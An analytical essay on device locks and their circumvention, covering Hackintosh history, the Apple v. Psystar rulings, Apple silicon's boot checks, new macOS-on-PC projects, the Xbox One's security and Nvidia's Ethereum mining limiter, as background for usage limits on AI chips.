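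*OpenCore is Dead and Apple Killed It* predicted that even brilliant developers would not get a later version of macOS running on Intel machines, partly because too few people had the skill and free time. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *macOS on PC becomes possible again thanks to Apple Silicon translator* reported that a new project, Stela, was running one on Intel machines, slowly and not very reliably. Quandt (2026), in *MacOS auf Intel-PCs*, thought AI coding tools probably helped explain Stela's quick progress.

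## What copyright law stopped and what it left alone

In April 2008, two years after volunteers first got past Apple's encryption, a small Florida company called Psystar began selling PCs with Mac OS X installed. It offered a $399 alternative to a Mac. Steve Jobs had driven the last licensed Mac clones out of business almost a decade earlier, and Psystar had no such licence. It didn't need much technical skill, because getting an ordinary PC to run Mac OS X was no longer hard, as Elmer-DeWitt (2008) pointed out in *What's wrong with a $399 Mac?*

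Apple sued in California on 3 July 2008 and won in the district court in November 2009 and on appeal in September 2011. Hobbyists were also running macOS on non-Apple computers at home, and they carried on.

### The licence and the master copy

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2009) quotes Apple's Mac OS X licence at length. The licence described the software as "licensed, not sold" and required users to promise not to run it "on any non-Apple-Labeled computer" or help anyone else do so. Apple's licence for the 2016 version said "Apple-branded" instead but kept the restriction.

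In *Apple Inc. v. Psystar Corp* (2011), Judge Mary Schroeder, writing for the Ninth Circuit, described how Psystar made its computers. The company bought a copy of Mac OS X, installed it on a Mac mini and downloaded Apple's updates. It then copied the result to a non-Apple computer, added its own bootloader and kernel extensions, and used this altered version as the master copy for the machines it sold. It also shipped an unopened Mac OS X disc with its computers so that it could say it had bought a copy for each one. But Apple's expert examined nine Psystar computers and found that three came without a disc and five had a different version on the hard drive from the one on the disc.

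### Why paying for the discs was no defence

Psystar argued that it had paid for its copies of Mac OS X and could do as it liked with them. US law gives the buyer of a book roughly this freedom. Under the first-sale doctrine, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1908, a publisher cannot control the resale of a book by printing conditions on it. Psystar said copyright likewise let Apple control the copying and distribution of Mac OS X, but not what customers did with copies they had bought.

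The first-sale doctrine covers only lawfully made copies, and Psystar had made the copies on its hard drives from its own master, so the trial judge, William Alsup, did not have to decide who owned the discs. Psystar called this an efficient way of installing software it had bought. Alsup compared it to an earlier case in which a sheriff's department bought 3,663 licences for a program and installed it on 6,007 computers. The department's method of copying was acceptable, but it had made more copies than it had paid for, and in Alsup's view Psystar had also exceeded what Apple allowed.

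Psystar also denied making a derivative work, which is a new work based on an existing one and needs the copyright owner's permission. It said it had only added and removed whole files and had not rewritten any of Apple's code. Alsup thought replacing some files while copying the others was enough to produce a substantially different version.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California also held that Psystar's customers infringed Apple's copyright by turning on their computers, because a computer copies parts of its operating system into memory each time it starts. It held Psystar liable for encouraging this infringement. Psystar did not contest the claim, so the reasoning received little scrutiny. Still, it would seem to apply to anyone who starts a Hackintosh at home, including someone who bought the disc from Apple. Apple therefore seems to have had a legal argument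 against hobbyists, even if it left them alone.

Psystar did not challenge the infringement findings on appeal. Schroeder still addressed the discs, and held that customers bought the disc but only licensed the software on it, so the first-sale doctrine did not apply to the software. The lawyer Venkat Balasubramani observed in *Court Rejects Copyright Misuse Defense Against Apple and Affirms License Restrictions* that the court spent less than a page on this question. The precedent the court followed concerned design software for architects and engineers, who are more sophisticated buyers than most of Apple's customers.

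### Was Apple misusing its copyright?

On appeal Psystar relied mainly on copyright misuse, a defence that stops an owner from enforcing a copyright while using it to control something the copyright does not cover. Judges borrowed the idea from patent law. In 1942 the Supreme Court refused to enforce a patent on a salt-tablet machine because the owner required customers to buy its unpatented tablets as well. Apple's position looked similar, since it used its copyright in an operating system to control whose computer the customer bought.

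Alsup had already dismissed Psystar's antitrust claims. In February 2009 he allowed the misuse claims to proceed but refused related unfair competition claims because Psystar had not identified conduct that violated or threatened to violate antitrust law, according to Loh's *Some Requirements for Pleading Copyright Misuse Counterclaims*. Psystar's complaint covered the technical lock as well as the licence, and accused Apple of using "dubious" claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) to frighten off competitors.

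Psystar's closest precedent was *Alcatel*, a 1999 case from another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit. A maker of telephone switching systems had licensed its software for use only with its own hardware, much as Apple did. A rival had to copy the software to develop and test expansion cards for those systems. The court held that the licence was a misuse of copyright.

Schroeder distinguished the two cases by what the licences prevented. Apple restricted only its own software. Psystar could still write an operating system for its computers, and Apple's customers could put other companies' components in their Macs. Alsup had similarly reasoned that Apple had stopped people from using Mac OS X on competitors' products but had not stopped them from using those products.

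Balasubramani considered the Ninth Circuit's approach too narrow because it looked only at the licence's express terms, whereas the Fifth Circuit had asked whether the licence prevented a rival from developing its product in practice. The criticism is fair, but Psystar would probably have lost under a broader test too. The card maker in the Fifth Circuit case had used someone else's software to develop its own product, while Psystar was selling Apple's software as part of its product.

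### An "effective" lock with a public key

The DMCA bans bypassing a lock only if the lock "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. It separately bans selling tools for bypassing such locks. Psystar decrypted parts of Mac OS X during production, and the computers it sold contained software that did the same. Psystar argued that the lock could not be effective because anyone could find the key on the internet.

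The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument. Alsup wrote that the encryption kept out anyone who tried to use Mac OS X without the key, "[a]nd that is all that is required". He quoted an earlier ruling that a measure can be effective even if tools for circumventing it are widely available.

By this standard almost any encryption is effective, because the test covers only what happens to people without the key, however easy the key is to get. Apple's lock was broken quickly but received the same legal protection as an unbroken one. A court's ruling that a lock is effective therefore doesn't show how strong it is technically.

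Alsup had sealed the court papers describing how the lock worked, without giving specific reasons, and Schroeder later told him to reconsider. AppleInsider reported that Alsup then refused to keep the information secret because it was already widely published. He thus found both that the lock was effective and that its workings were public knowledge, and the two findings are legally compatible.

The holding has received less scrutiny than its importance might suggest. Balasubramani noticed that the appeal opinion hardly discusses the DMCA, although it upholds an injunction that enforces the statute. The reasoning about effectiveness comes from one trial judge, who cited rulings by other trial judges.

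### Shutting Psystar down

Psystar was short of money well before it lost. It filed for bankruptcy in May 2009, which delayed Apple's lawsuit, and MacRumors' *Psystar Files for Bankruptcy* (2009) reported speculation that its backers had given up on it. After the November ruling, Psystar agreed to pay $1,337,550 in damages and almost exactly the same amount for Apple's legal costs, though it did not have to pay immediately, according to MacRumors' *Psystar Agrees to Pay Nearly $2.7 Million in Settlement With Apple* (2009). In return, Apple dropped its other claims, including breach of contract, so the court did not rule on whether Psystar had broken the licence as a contract.

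In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Permanent Injunction* (2009), Alsup called Psystar's ability to pay damages "highly suspect" because its costs had exceeded its revenues in both 2008 and 2009. He also thought that damages could not repair the harm to Apple's reputation. Mac OS X worked less well on Psystar's machines, and customers tended to blame Apple and repeatedly contacted it for help.

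The injunction, dated 15 December 2009, had more practical force. It required Psystar to stop copying and selling Mac OS X by the end of the month and to destroy its circumvention tools immediately. Psystar also had to report under oath on how it had complied. If it disobeyed, Apple could ask the court to hold it in contempt. By the time of the injunction, news outlets were reporting that Psystar had stopped selling computers with Mac OS X installed.

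Psystar still had a software-only product, Rebel EFI. As far as Alsup could tell, it let people install Snow Leopard, the 2009 version of Mac OS X, on their own PCs. Balasubramani later wondered whether Psystar might have won if it had sold unaltered discs and supplied the extra software separately. That would have removed the master copy, on which much of the copyright ruling depended. But it probably would not have been enough, because the DMCA's ban on selling circumvention tools applies even if the customer does all the copying.

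A ruling on Rebel EFI might have settled the question, but Psystar avoided explaining clearly what the product did. Alsup declined to approve a product he knew so little about and warned that Psystar would be selling it "at its peril". Schroeder also refused to exempt Rebel EFI from the injunction. Psystar then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the Court declined.

### The people Apple did not sue

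Apple's dealings with hobbyists started earlier and went less far. In 2005 it demanded that a French website take down videos of Mac OS X for Intel, according to eWeek's *Apple Demands French Web Site Remove OS X on Intel Videos*. The article also quotes a representative of the OSx86 Project, a forum with more than 6,000 registered users and nearly 40,000 visitors a day, who said the project did not support using pirated copies of the system but could not control what people did with the information they found there.

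In February 2006 Apple sent the project a notice alleging DMCA violations. The Register (2006) reported that the organisers took the forum offline while they looked for posts to remove. A second site, Win2OSX.net, shut down completely, according to e-ChannelNews. The notices arrived in the same week as the bypass for version 10.4.4. They did not stop the volunteers from working on Apple's next updates that spring.

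Apple does not appear ever to have sued anyone for running a Hackintosh at home. It has not explained why, but such suits would have been expensive and achieved little. Apple would have had to identify each user and bring a separate case against someone who had made no money from the infringement. Its agreed legal costs in the Psystar case alone came to more than $1.3 million. Winning would have stopped one user, or perhaps one developer, while everyone else kept their copies of the bootloader. Some of the defendants would also have been Apple customers.

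The volunteers avoided commerce. In June 2020 a seller calling itself OpenCore Computer, after their bootloader, advertised a ready-made Hackintosh named the Velociraptor. In a statement printed by MacRumors (2020), the developers called the business an "illicit criminal scam" and stressed that they worked unpaid and for fun. Their anger was probably sincere, but they also had a legal reason to keep their distance, because the DMCA's criminal penalties apply to wilful violations for financial gain.

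OpenCore Computer accepted only Bitcoin, which might have made its owners harder to trace. It disappeared before Apple could sue, as The Mac Observer's *Commercial Hackintosh Gone Before the Lawyers Can Stop Drooling* reported. It is unclear whether the company ever meant to deliver a computer.

### A seller in Hamburg

PearC, a brand of the German company HyperMegaNet, sold Mac clones openly. It launched in early 2009, while Apple was suing Psystar, with a basic model at 599 euros. PearC relied on German contract law. A spokesman quoted in AppleInsider's *German clone maker "not afraid" of Apple* argued that restrictions which appear only after a sale are invalid in Germany, and customers could not read Apple's licence until they had bought the software and started installing it. OSNews thought Apple might sue in Germany too, and that German law could lead to a different result.

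In July 2009 PearC expanded into France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and Apple still had not contacted it, according to Softpedia's *Mac Cloner PearC Expands its Business* (2009). The company later sold PCs with Mountain Lion, the 2012 version of macOS, so it outlasted Psystar by some years. It left Apple's files unaltered and used the volunteers' Chameleon bootloader, so it avoided making the kind of modified master copy that had hurt Psystar in court. There is no sign that Apple ever sued PearC.

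PearC's survival does not prove its argument was right. The argument addressed only the licence as a contract, but Apple beat Psystar on copyright and circumvention. No German court seems to have considered either issue for PearC. Apple may have thought the company too small to bother with, or may not have wanted to risk a loss in Germany that could encourage others.

Apple's success against Psystar depended on having a defendant it could name and a court whose orders that defendant had to obey. Psystar had little money, but the injunction still worked because Psystar needed customers, advertising and a public address to run its business, and the court could threaten all of these. Hobbyists had no sales to lose. A foreign seller could force Apple to start a new case under another country's law, and a smuggling network or a hostile government would be even harder to bring before a US judge.

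## What changed when Apple designed its own processors

On 22 June 2020 Apple announced that Macs would move from Intel's processors to its own, which it calls Apple silicon. The first models, with a chip called the M1, appeared late that year. People have been guessing since the announcement when Apple would drop Intel Macs (Eclectic Light, *What’s the future for your Intel Mac?*, 2025).

Intel Macs shared most of their important parts with PCs, so volunteers could usually find or write the drivers they needed. Apple silicon ended that overlap. It also extended the startup checks on the last Intel Macs, which had begun verifying each piece of software as it loaded. The loss of shared parts has caused Hackintosh volunteers far more trouble than the stricter verification.

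### A security chip for Intel Macs

On older Intel Macs, the firmware loaded the macOS bootloader from the disk without checking it, and the bootloader loaded the kernel without checking it either, as Apple's *Boot process for an Intel-based Mac* explains. The firmware did check its own updates for Apple's signature. But someone with physical access could attach equipment to the chip that stored the firmware and write malicious code directly to it, according to Apple's *UEFI firmware security in an Intel-based Mac*.

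The T2, a separate security chip in later Intel Macs, closed most of these gaps. It starts first, from its own permanent code, and verifies its software and then the Intel processor's firmware, which the processor fetches from the T2's memory. The firmware then checks the signature on the macOS bootloader, and the bootloader checks the signature on the file that holds Apple's kernel extensions. If any check fails, the Mac enters a recovery mode. Owners could still install Windows, because Apple included certificates for Microsoft's bootloaders.

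All this made a Mac harder to tamper with but did little to stop Hackintoshes. The T2 checks the software a Mac is about to run, whereas Apple's older lock checked which machine macOS was running on. Apple could not make macOS require a T2 while it still supported Macs without one, so only a few features, such as iPhone Mirroring, came to depend on it.

### How an Apple silicon Mac starts

Apple silicon moves the T2's work into the main processor. Startup begins with the Boot ROM, code built into the hardware that nobody can change. According to Eclectic Light's *What happens in early kernel boot on Apple silicon?* (2026), this code verifies and runs the next stage, and if it can't, the Mac waits for recovery over a USB cable.

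The next stage is the Low-Level Bootloader. According to Apple, it checks the signatures on firmware for the smaller processors inside the chip, such as those that run the storage and display. It also reads the LocalPolicy, a file that records the owner's chosen security level. It then verifies and starts a program called iBoot. Before macOS starts, iBoot checks a digital fingerprint of the whole disk volume that holds the system.

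The Secure Enclave, an isolated security processor within the chip, signs the LocalPolicy with a private key available only inside that computer. A stored value stops anyone from restoring an older, laxer policy. Apple signs the rest during installation, when the Mac sends a request to a central Apple server and receives a signed file that it checks at every startup. On the strictest setting, the signature on iBoot is also personalised to that Mac.

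Under Apple's 2006 lock, by contrast, every Intel Mac held the same key, and installing macOS did not involve a server. That key decrypted macOS, whereas the Secure Enclave's key signs the owner's settings. Apple's signatures matter only on a machine that checks them. Apple silicon is therefore very good at controlling what runs on a Mac, but its start-up sequence cannot stop macOS from running on other computers.

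Apple even lets owners relax the checks. On the loosest setting, Permissive Security, a Mac will start a kernel that its owner has built and signed. *T2 vs M1 vs iOS Boot Process* (2021) found the M1's boot sequence nearly identical to the iPhone's, except that Macs can start from other disks and run third-party kernels. So Apple already had a working design for a closed computer and chose to open it for the Mac.

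### Linux on Apple's chips

Asahi Linux, a project that brings Linux to Apple silicon Macs, relies on that permission. Its developers don't have to break a lock, so their progress gives some idea of how much work it takes just to support undocumented hardware.

Apple has helped a little by fixing a couple of bugs in its start-up tools that appear only when someone starts a kernel other than Apple's, according to Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2026) for June. That month, Linux disappeared from the start-up menu in a test version of macOS 27 because Apple's tools began checking a disk marker they had previously ignored. Asahi's installer now sets the marker. The same release also changed the size of a number that the battery controller reports, so Linux could misread a healthy battery as a failed one and shut the computer down.

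Most of the effort has gone into finding out how Apple's parts work. Asahi Linux reported in February 2026 that, after five years, it still maintained 858 patches on top of ordinary Linux, totalling 83,000 lines of code, 21,000 of them in the graphics driver. To send a picture through a USB-C port, the developers had to work out how four pieces of Apple hardware operated, write a driver for each and get them working together. Asahi Linux wrote that the project's reputation had come "at a great personal cost to many".

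Adding Linux support for Thunderbolt, a fast connection for docks and other devices, on Apple's computers took one developer nearly five years alongside other work. Almost every other computer maker had used Intel's Thunderbolt controllers, so Linux's developers had written its code for controllers that behaved like Intel's, but Apple had designed its own. In November, Asahi Linux was shipping a first version that did not yet work with most docks.

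Developers have to redo some of their work for new chips. Apple introduced the M3 in late 2023, and Calligeros (2026), in *M2*, announced the first official Asahi release for it on 6 September 2026, without sleep or HDMI output. By November sleep worked, but the developers had only just got the M3's graphics processor to draw a triangle, the traditional first test. On the M5, they could get no further than a text screen. The work goes much faster when Apple doesn't change a part. Its audio controller has stayed the same since the M1, so adding sound on the M3 took little more than new configuration files.

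macOS for Apple silicon is written to use Apple's graphics processor, storage controller, Secure Enclave and interrupt controller, which signals the processor when a device needs attention. No other company sells these parts. Hackintosh builders used to buy the same Wi-Fi cards that Apple fitted to Macs, but they can get an Apple graphics processor only by buying an Apple product. On another company's computer, software has to imitate the graphics processor closely enough for macOS to work with the imitation.

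An imitation Mac would also have to keep up with changes between macOS releases. Apple pairs the firmware for its graphics and display hardware with a particular version of macOS, so it doesn't need to keep the way they communicate stable, as Asahi Linux noted in August. But an imitation can start out much cruder than Asahi, whose developers want a computer that people can use all day. At first, it needs only the parts that macOS requires to reach the desktop.

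### The end of Intel support

For five years Hackintosh builders could ignore most of this, because Apple kept releasing macOS for Intel Macs, up to and including Tahoe. Apple released macOS 27 on 14 September 2026, the date given in TechRadar's *Apple’s AI-packed macOS 27 upgrade for Macs launches on September 14*. As MacRumors' *macOS 27 Will Mark the End of an Era* (2026) explained before the release, it runs only on Macs with an M-series chip and on the MacBook Neo, a laptop with an iPhone-class processor.

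Security patches for Tahoe on Intel Macs will probably end around autumn 2028. Ars Technica expected them to continue for about two years after macOS 27 came out. AppleInsider's *How and when macOS will finally stop support for Intel apps* says Apple promised three years of updates for Tahoe, which came out in September 2025, though a heading in the same article gives autumn 2029 as the end.

Intel Hackintoshes can keep running Tahoe after that, though without fixes for newly discovered flaws. They may run short of new programs sooner. macOS 28 will stop running Intel programs on Apple silicon Macs, apart from some older games, so developers will have less reason to make Intel versions.

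### macOS on other companies' chips

Apple silicon belongs to the ARM family of processors, which other companies also make, so an ARM computer from another manufacturer was an obvious candidate for a new Hackintosh. None appeared for years, until an engineer known as Miguel C showed macOS 27 running on an Asus laptop in October 2026. The laptop had a Snapdragon X2 Elite, an ARM processor from Qualcomm. Windows Central's *Hackintosh was supposed to be dead. Then someone put macOS on Snapdragon* reported that the project, Snapintosh, reached the desktop with working graphics acceleration. Its developer called it "usable but not yet smooth". AppleInsider's *One particular Windows ARM laptop can be made into a Hackintosh* (2026) reported that it supported only that laptop, without sound, cameras or sleep.

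Stela, the project that runs macOS on Intel and AMD machines, came three weeks later. Antipov's *Процессоры Intel, AMD и Snapdragon вместо Mac* (2026) dates its first public version to 11 November. Intel and AMD processors cannot run ARM instructions, so Stela translates them, along with the commands macOS sends to the graphics processor. According to HardverFokusz's *Stela* (2026), the PC appears to macOS as an M2 Mac mini, and the developer says the copy of macOS is unmodified.

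Most programs start under Stela, but very slowly, according to AppleInsider's *Hackintosh may be lurching back to life with Stela* (2026). KMUG's *애플 실리콘용 macOS를 인텔·AMD PC에서 구동하는 ‘Stela’ 공개* (2026) lists Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and sound as missing and describes Stela as not yet good enough for real use.

QEMU, a standard emulator for running one computer's software on another, can reproduce the virtual Mac that Apple's software provides for running one copy of macOS inside another. But according to QEMU's *VMApple machine emulation*, this works only on an Apple silicon Mac and only with macOS 12, a version from 2021.

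### Why did it take six years?

In 2005, volunteers had macOS running on ordinary PCs about two months after Apple announced its move to Intel. After Apple announced its move to its own processors in 2020, they needed more than six years, and neither Snapintosh nor Stela yet compares with the Intel Hackintoshes that people used for daily work. The difference may be because Apple's checks had become stronger, its hardware was too hard to replace, or fewer people wanted a Hackintosh once Macs improved.

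Stela is evidence against stronger checks being the main cause. If they were, macOS should fail to run even on a good imitation of a Mac. But if Stela's copy of macOS really is unmodified, a simulated Mac mini can pass whatever tests macOS runs on the way to the desktop. The remaining faults also look like the result of missing or unfinished drivers. In 2005 the check could be the only obstacle left on a suitable PC, whereas these projects reached the desktop with much of the computer still not working. Checks could matter more later. Apple's online services might require a signature from a genuine Secure Enclave, which no imitation could produce, and it is not yet clear how those services handle these machines.

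Stela shows that software can stand in for Apple's parts, so the hardware explanation is wrong in its strict form. The evidence fits a weaker version well, that replacing those parts took more skilled labour than anyone was willing to give. Snapintosh runs on a processor that executes ARM instructions directly, as a Mac's does, but it still lacks sound, cameras and sleep. This suggests that the parts around the processor are a large share of the problem. The comparison is imperfect because different people wrote Snapintosh and Stela for different machines, and both projects are very new.

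That work may be getting easier. Quandt suspects that AI coding tools helped with Stela, and they may have helped with Snapintosh too, since Miguel C spoke of "de-slopifying the codebase". Where software is tied to hardware mainly because imitating the hardware is tedious, the tie will weaken as these tools improve, on Macs and on other systems.

Apple's processors have removed one reason to build a Hackintosh. Windows Central pointed out that even a perfect Snapintosh would not beat a MacBook with an M-series chip, since Apple is generally thought to make the best ARM processors. Price and choice of hardware are still reasons to want one. HardverFokusz reported that people rushed to Stela's chat server and posted photographs of macOS almost starting. That first-week rush shows interest, but not how many people would use a Snapintosh every day.

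Until September 2026, however, anyone who wanted a Hackintosh could build an Intel one and run the latest macOS on it. This was easier and worked better, so few people had a reason to attempt anything else. Both new projects surfaced within two months of the first macOS without an Intel version. The long gap may therefore be weaker evidence of the strength of Apple's hardware dependence than it seems. The timing isn't conclusive, though, because AI coding tools were improving over the same period.

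Better evidence would help distinguish between the explanations for the delay. If an Apple update stopped a working imitation but not real M2 Macs, and developers traced the failure to a test of the machine's identity, that would support the explanation based on Apple's checks. If each new driver brought the imitation steadily closer to a usable computer, that would support the hardware explanation. To measure demand, someone could ask former Hackintosh owners whether they had bought Macs and why, or count how many people kept using Stela once it ran at a reasonable speed. Stela is less than a month old, so most of this evidence will have to wait. For now, the work of replacing Apple's parts and the easier Intel alternative together explain the delay better than the checks do.

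Apple's newest chips could change that. From the M4 on, macOS stops early in start-up unless it can contact a separate program that controls the computer's memory, and this program needs a protected mode specific to Apple's processors. On the M5, macOS also requires a set of small isolated programs, one of which draws the indicator that shows when the camera is on. Apple added these features to protect Macs from attackers, but an imitation of a newer Mac would have to reproduce them too. That may be feasible, since Asahi's developers have run macOS under their own monitoring software on M4 and M5 Macs, though they were using genuine Apple hardware.

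Stela avoids the problem by imitating an M2. As with the shared key in Intel Macs, this will work as long as new versions of macOS support the older machines. macOS 27 still supports even the M1.

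## What game consoles and graphics-card limits show

Apple kept using its Intel lock for nearly twelve years after volunteers had broken it, so macOS may be a poor guide to what a determined manufacturer can do. Microsoft had more to lose with its Xbox One game console and worked much harder to protect it. In 2021, Nvidia tried to slow its graphics cards when their owners used them for one profitable purpose, mining cryptocurrency. That limit is the closest precedent for an AI chip that restricts its owner.

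### The Xbox One

Console makers often sell their machines for less than they cost to build and earn the money back on games, so piracy can threaten the whole business. Tony Chen had worked on preventing cheating and piracy on the Xbox since 2011, according to his Microsoft profile, *Tony Chen*. In the conference talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) pointed out that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games.

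Chen gave a similar talk at another conference that year. An account of it by the firmware company 3mdeb, *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), explains that Microsoft treated the console's owner as the attacker. Microsoft wanted to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600, not to make the console unbreakable. An owner who could save less than that on games would have no reason to attack it. A buyer with thousands of AI chips could justify spending far more than the owner of one console.

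An attacker with $600 cannot buy the tools that chip makers use to examine and alter circuits. Microsoft therefore trusted only the inside of the console's main processor. It assumed that owners would attack every pin on the chip and could tamper with anything the processor read from the disk or from memory. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on circuit boards, explain why the edge of a chip is a sensible boundary. The features an attacker must reach on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those inside a chip, so a soldering iron works on the board but not inside the chip. They add that attacks inside the chip become a realistic threat when the attacker is a state.

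The Xbox One had a dedicated security processor that checked each stage of startup. Keys were available only during the stage that needed them. Apple had used one key for every Intel Mac, but Microsoft changed its keys with each software version. According to Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, breaking one version therefore did not let an attacker decrypt or run later ones.

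The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013 (Windows Report, *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked*, 2026). More than ten years later, in 2024, two researchers released a partial break that also worked on the newer Xbox Series consoles. It gave users full control of the part of the system that runs apps but did not allow piracy, according to Wccftech's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*. Microsoft soon patched the flaw (Xbox One Research, *A few things have happened since the last news recap*, 2024).

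In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a much deeper break of the Xbox One. TechSpot's *Hacker unveils exploit cracks unbreakable Xbox One silicon* (2026) called it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. The exploit defeats the Boot ROM, the permanent code that runs first, so Microsoft cannot fix the flaw with an update. But it works only on the 2013 model, and each console needs several hardware modifications, according to Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived Xbox One receives its first major hack* (2026). The lock had held for more than twelve years, and Microsoft had been selling the Xbox One's successors for over five years, so the break came too late to do Microsoft much harm.

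The console may still meet Chen's target even after the break, because an owner who has to do difficult work on an old console could easily put in more than $600 worth of effort. That might change if someone makes the work routine. In 2011 two hackers published an attack on the previous console, the Xbox 360, that also needed physical work on each machine, and people could reproduce it with cheap equipment, according to Prado's history of the subject, *Breaking the console*.

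Good engineering probably explains only part of those twelve years. Microsoft also gave Xbox One owners a developer mode for running their own programs. Course slides from the University of Waterloo suggest this sort of compromise to delay attacks, since some console hackers mainly want the freedom to use their hardware as they like. Apple did something similar by letting Mac owners boot Linux. Online services also discourage modification. Sony shuts modified PlayStation 4 consoles out of its network, and Prado thinks people who like playing online would lose more from this than they would gain from modifying their consoles.

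The PlayStation 4 is a rough comparison for the Xbox One because both went on sale in the same year. In 2019 Chen counted both consoles as uncracked. Prado also found no public break of the PlayStation's most basic hardware protection, but describes several attacks that ran unauthorised software on it, so losing access to online play evidently did not deter everyone. Sony could mitigate these attacks through updates.

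### Nvidia's limit on mining

The chips in graphics cards are also good at mining, the repetitive calculation by which people earned new units of cryptocurrencies such as Ethereum. In early 2021 a miner could make about $15 a day from one of Nvidia's best cards. Smith and Cutress (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* that professional miners were buying cards by the pallet, leaving fewer for gamers.

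Nvidia responded on 18 February 2021 by announcing that the RTX 3060, due on sale a week later, would mine Ethereum at about half the speed its hardware allowed. Wuebbling (2021) explained in the company's announcement, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, that the card's driver would recognise features of the Ethereum calculation and slow it down. Games and other programs would run normally. Nvidia also introduced a separate range of cards for professional miners, so it had a commercial reason to keep the two groups of customers apart.

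According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*, the limit was supposed to depend on a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. Less than three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia accidentally defeated the limit by giving developers and Windows testers a driver that lacked part of the limiting code. German technology sites found that the card mined at full speed with this driver. Nvidia withdrew the driver and said it had "inadvertently included code used for internal development".

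The withdrawal came too late because many people already had copies. Ryan Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that Nvidia's cards checked drivers for the company's signature, and this driver had a genuine one. The check could not detect that Nvidia had released the driver by mistake. The driver also had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it indefinitely. Some of the usage limits proposed for AI chips would reduce this problem by using permissions that expire.

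The mistake did less damage than it might have because the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of Nvidia's other checks for mining still worked. Nvidia limited more of its cards in May 2021, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022), and a revised version of the limit eventually covered nearly the whole range.

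Outsiders took longer than Nvidia to unlock the cards. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reported that mining software could reach about 70% of a limited card's full speed by August 2021. On 7 May 2022, a little over fourteen months after the RTX 3060 went on sale, the mining software company NiceHash announced that its program could reach full speed on all but two of the limited models. The Polish website Benchmark.pl confirmed this on one expensive card, but some RTX 3060 owners saw no improvement, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. Later that month, the program reached 90% of full speed on the last two models, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

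Ethereum then changed how it worked, and from 15 September 2022 nobody could mine it with a graphics card. By 13 October Nvidia had removed the limit in a new driver, without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022).

Nvidia's limit delayed miners more than its embarrassing start suggests. They had a full bypass for most cards for only about four months before they lost interest in Ethereum, and for much of the previous year they had managed only part of the speed they wanted. But Nvidia had limited only one of the many calculations the chip could do. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) pointed out that some miners worked around the limit by mining a second currency at the same time. This let them use all of a card's power without defeating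 the limit.

It is hard to tell whether gamers benefited. The Block reported that card prices had been falling since at least the start of 2022, but mining had also become less profitable, which would have lowered prices even without a limit.

Hackintosh developers worked unpaid and avoided anyone who sold their work. NiceHash, a business, announced its bypass under its own name, so Nvidia's limit also failed to prevent commercial use. An unlocked RTX 3060 earned only about $5 a day in March 2021, but a miner could install the same program on every card in a warehouse.

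### When one break serves everyone

In 2002, long before Nvidia's limit, Biddle, England and two other Microsoft employees explained why a single bypass can be enough to defeat a lock. Their paper, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, starts from three assumptions about films, songs and programs: some buyers of any widely sold work will get it in a form they can copy, people will copy it if they can and it interests them, and fast connections link those people to one another. A lock on a popular film therefore has to hold against every buyer, because one expert who gets past it can supply everyone else.

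A bypass can spread the same way a film does. Biddle and colleagues call a system weak against "break once, break everywhere" attacks if a break on one machine also works on others of its kind. Their example is the lock on DVDs, whose bypass spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although US law in principle made developing such bypasses a crime. Apple's Intel lock was weak in this sense because of the shared key, and Nvidia's limit because anyone could download a program that removed it.

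A manufacturer can stop a bypass from spreading by giving each unit its own secret key. An attacker who extracts the key from one machine then has to start again on the next. A bypass also spreads slowly if it requires physical work, since people can copy the instructions easily but still have to open and modify each machine.

Neither measure helps once somebody has a readable copy of something that runs anywhere. Breaking one film player is enough to release a film, because other people can watch the copy on ordinary equipment. A pirated console game still needs a console that will run it, so everyone who wants to play it has to modify one. Computing power cannot be copied, so breaking the protection on one chip helps people unlock others only if they can reuse the bypass.

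Biddle and colleagues also limit their argument to goods sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers, and they leave out military and industrial secrets. They expect less copying by companies, because companies mostly try to obey the law. They think even a weak lock can be highly effective if people share things only within small, isolated groups.

They thought tying a program to one machine was easier than protecting a film, though they observed that people had broken every such system so far. For such a system to succeed, they wrote, attackers must be unable to fake the machine's identity and must find it hard to alter the code that checks it. Apple's Intel lock met neither condition. Hackintosh users imitated a Mac's hardware tables and replaced the extension that supplied the key.

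The table compares that lock with the Xbox One, Nvidia's limit and three other consoles, for which the dates and outcomes come from Prado.

| Lock | What people wanted | Time to first public bypass | Did one break serve all units? | Could the maker repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| macOS on Intel Macs (2006) | macOS on cheaper or more flexible computers | About a month | Yes, every Mac had the same key | Only by updating or abandoning Macs already sold |
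| Xbox 360 (2005) | Unauthorised software, including pirated games | Six years at most | No, the 2011 attack needed work on each console | An earlier attack, yes; the 2011 one only in new consoles |
| PlayStation 3 (2006) | The same | About four years | Yes, one signing key served for all consoles that trusted it | Not easily, because the key was built into the console's basic protection |
| Nintendo Switch (2017) | The same | About a year | Every early console had the flaw, but each needed physical access | Only in new consoles |
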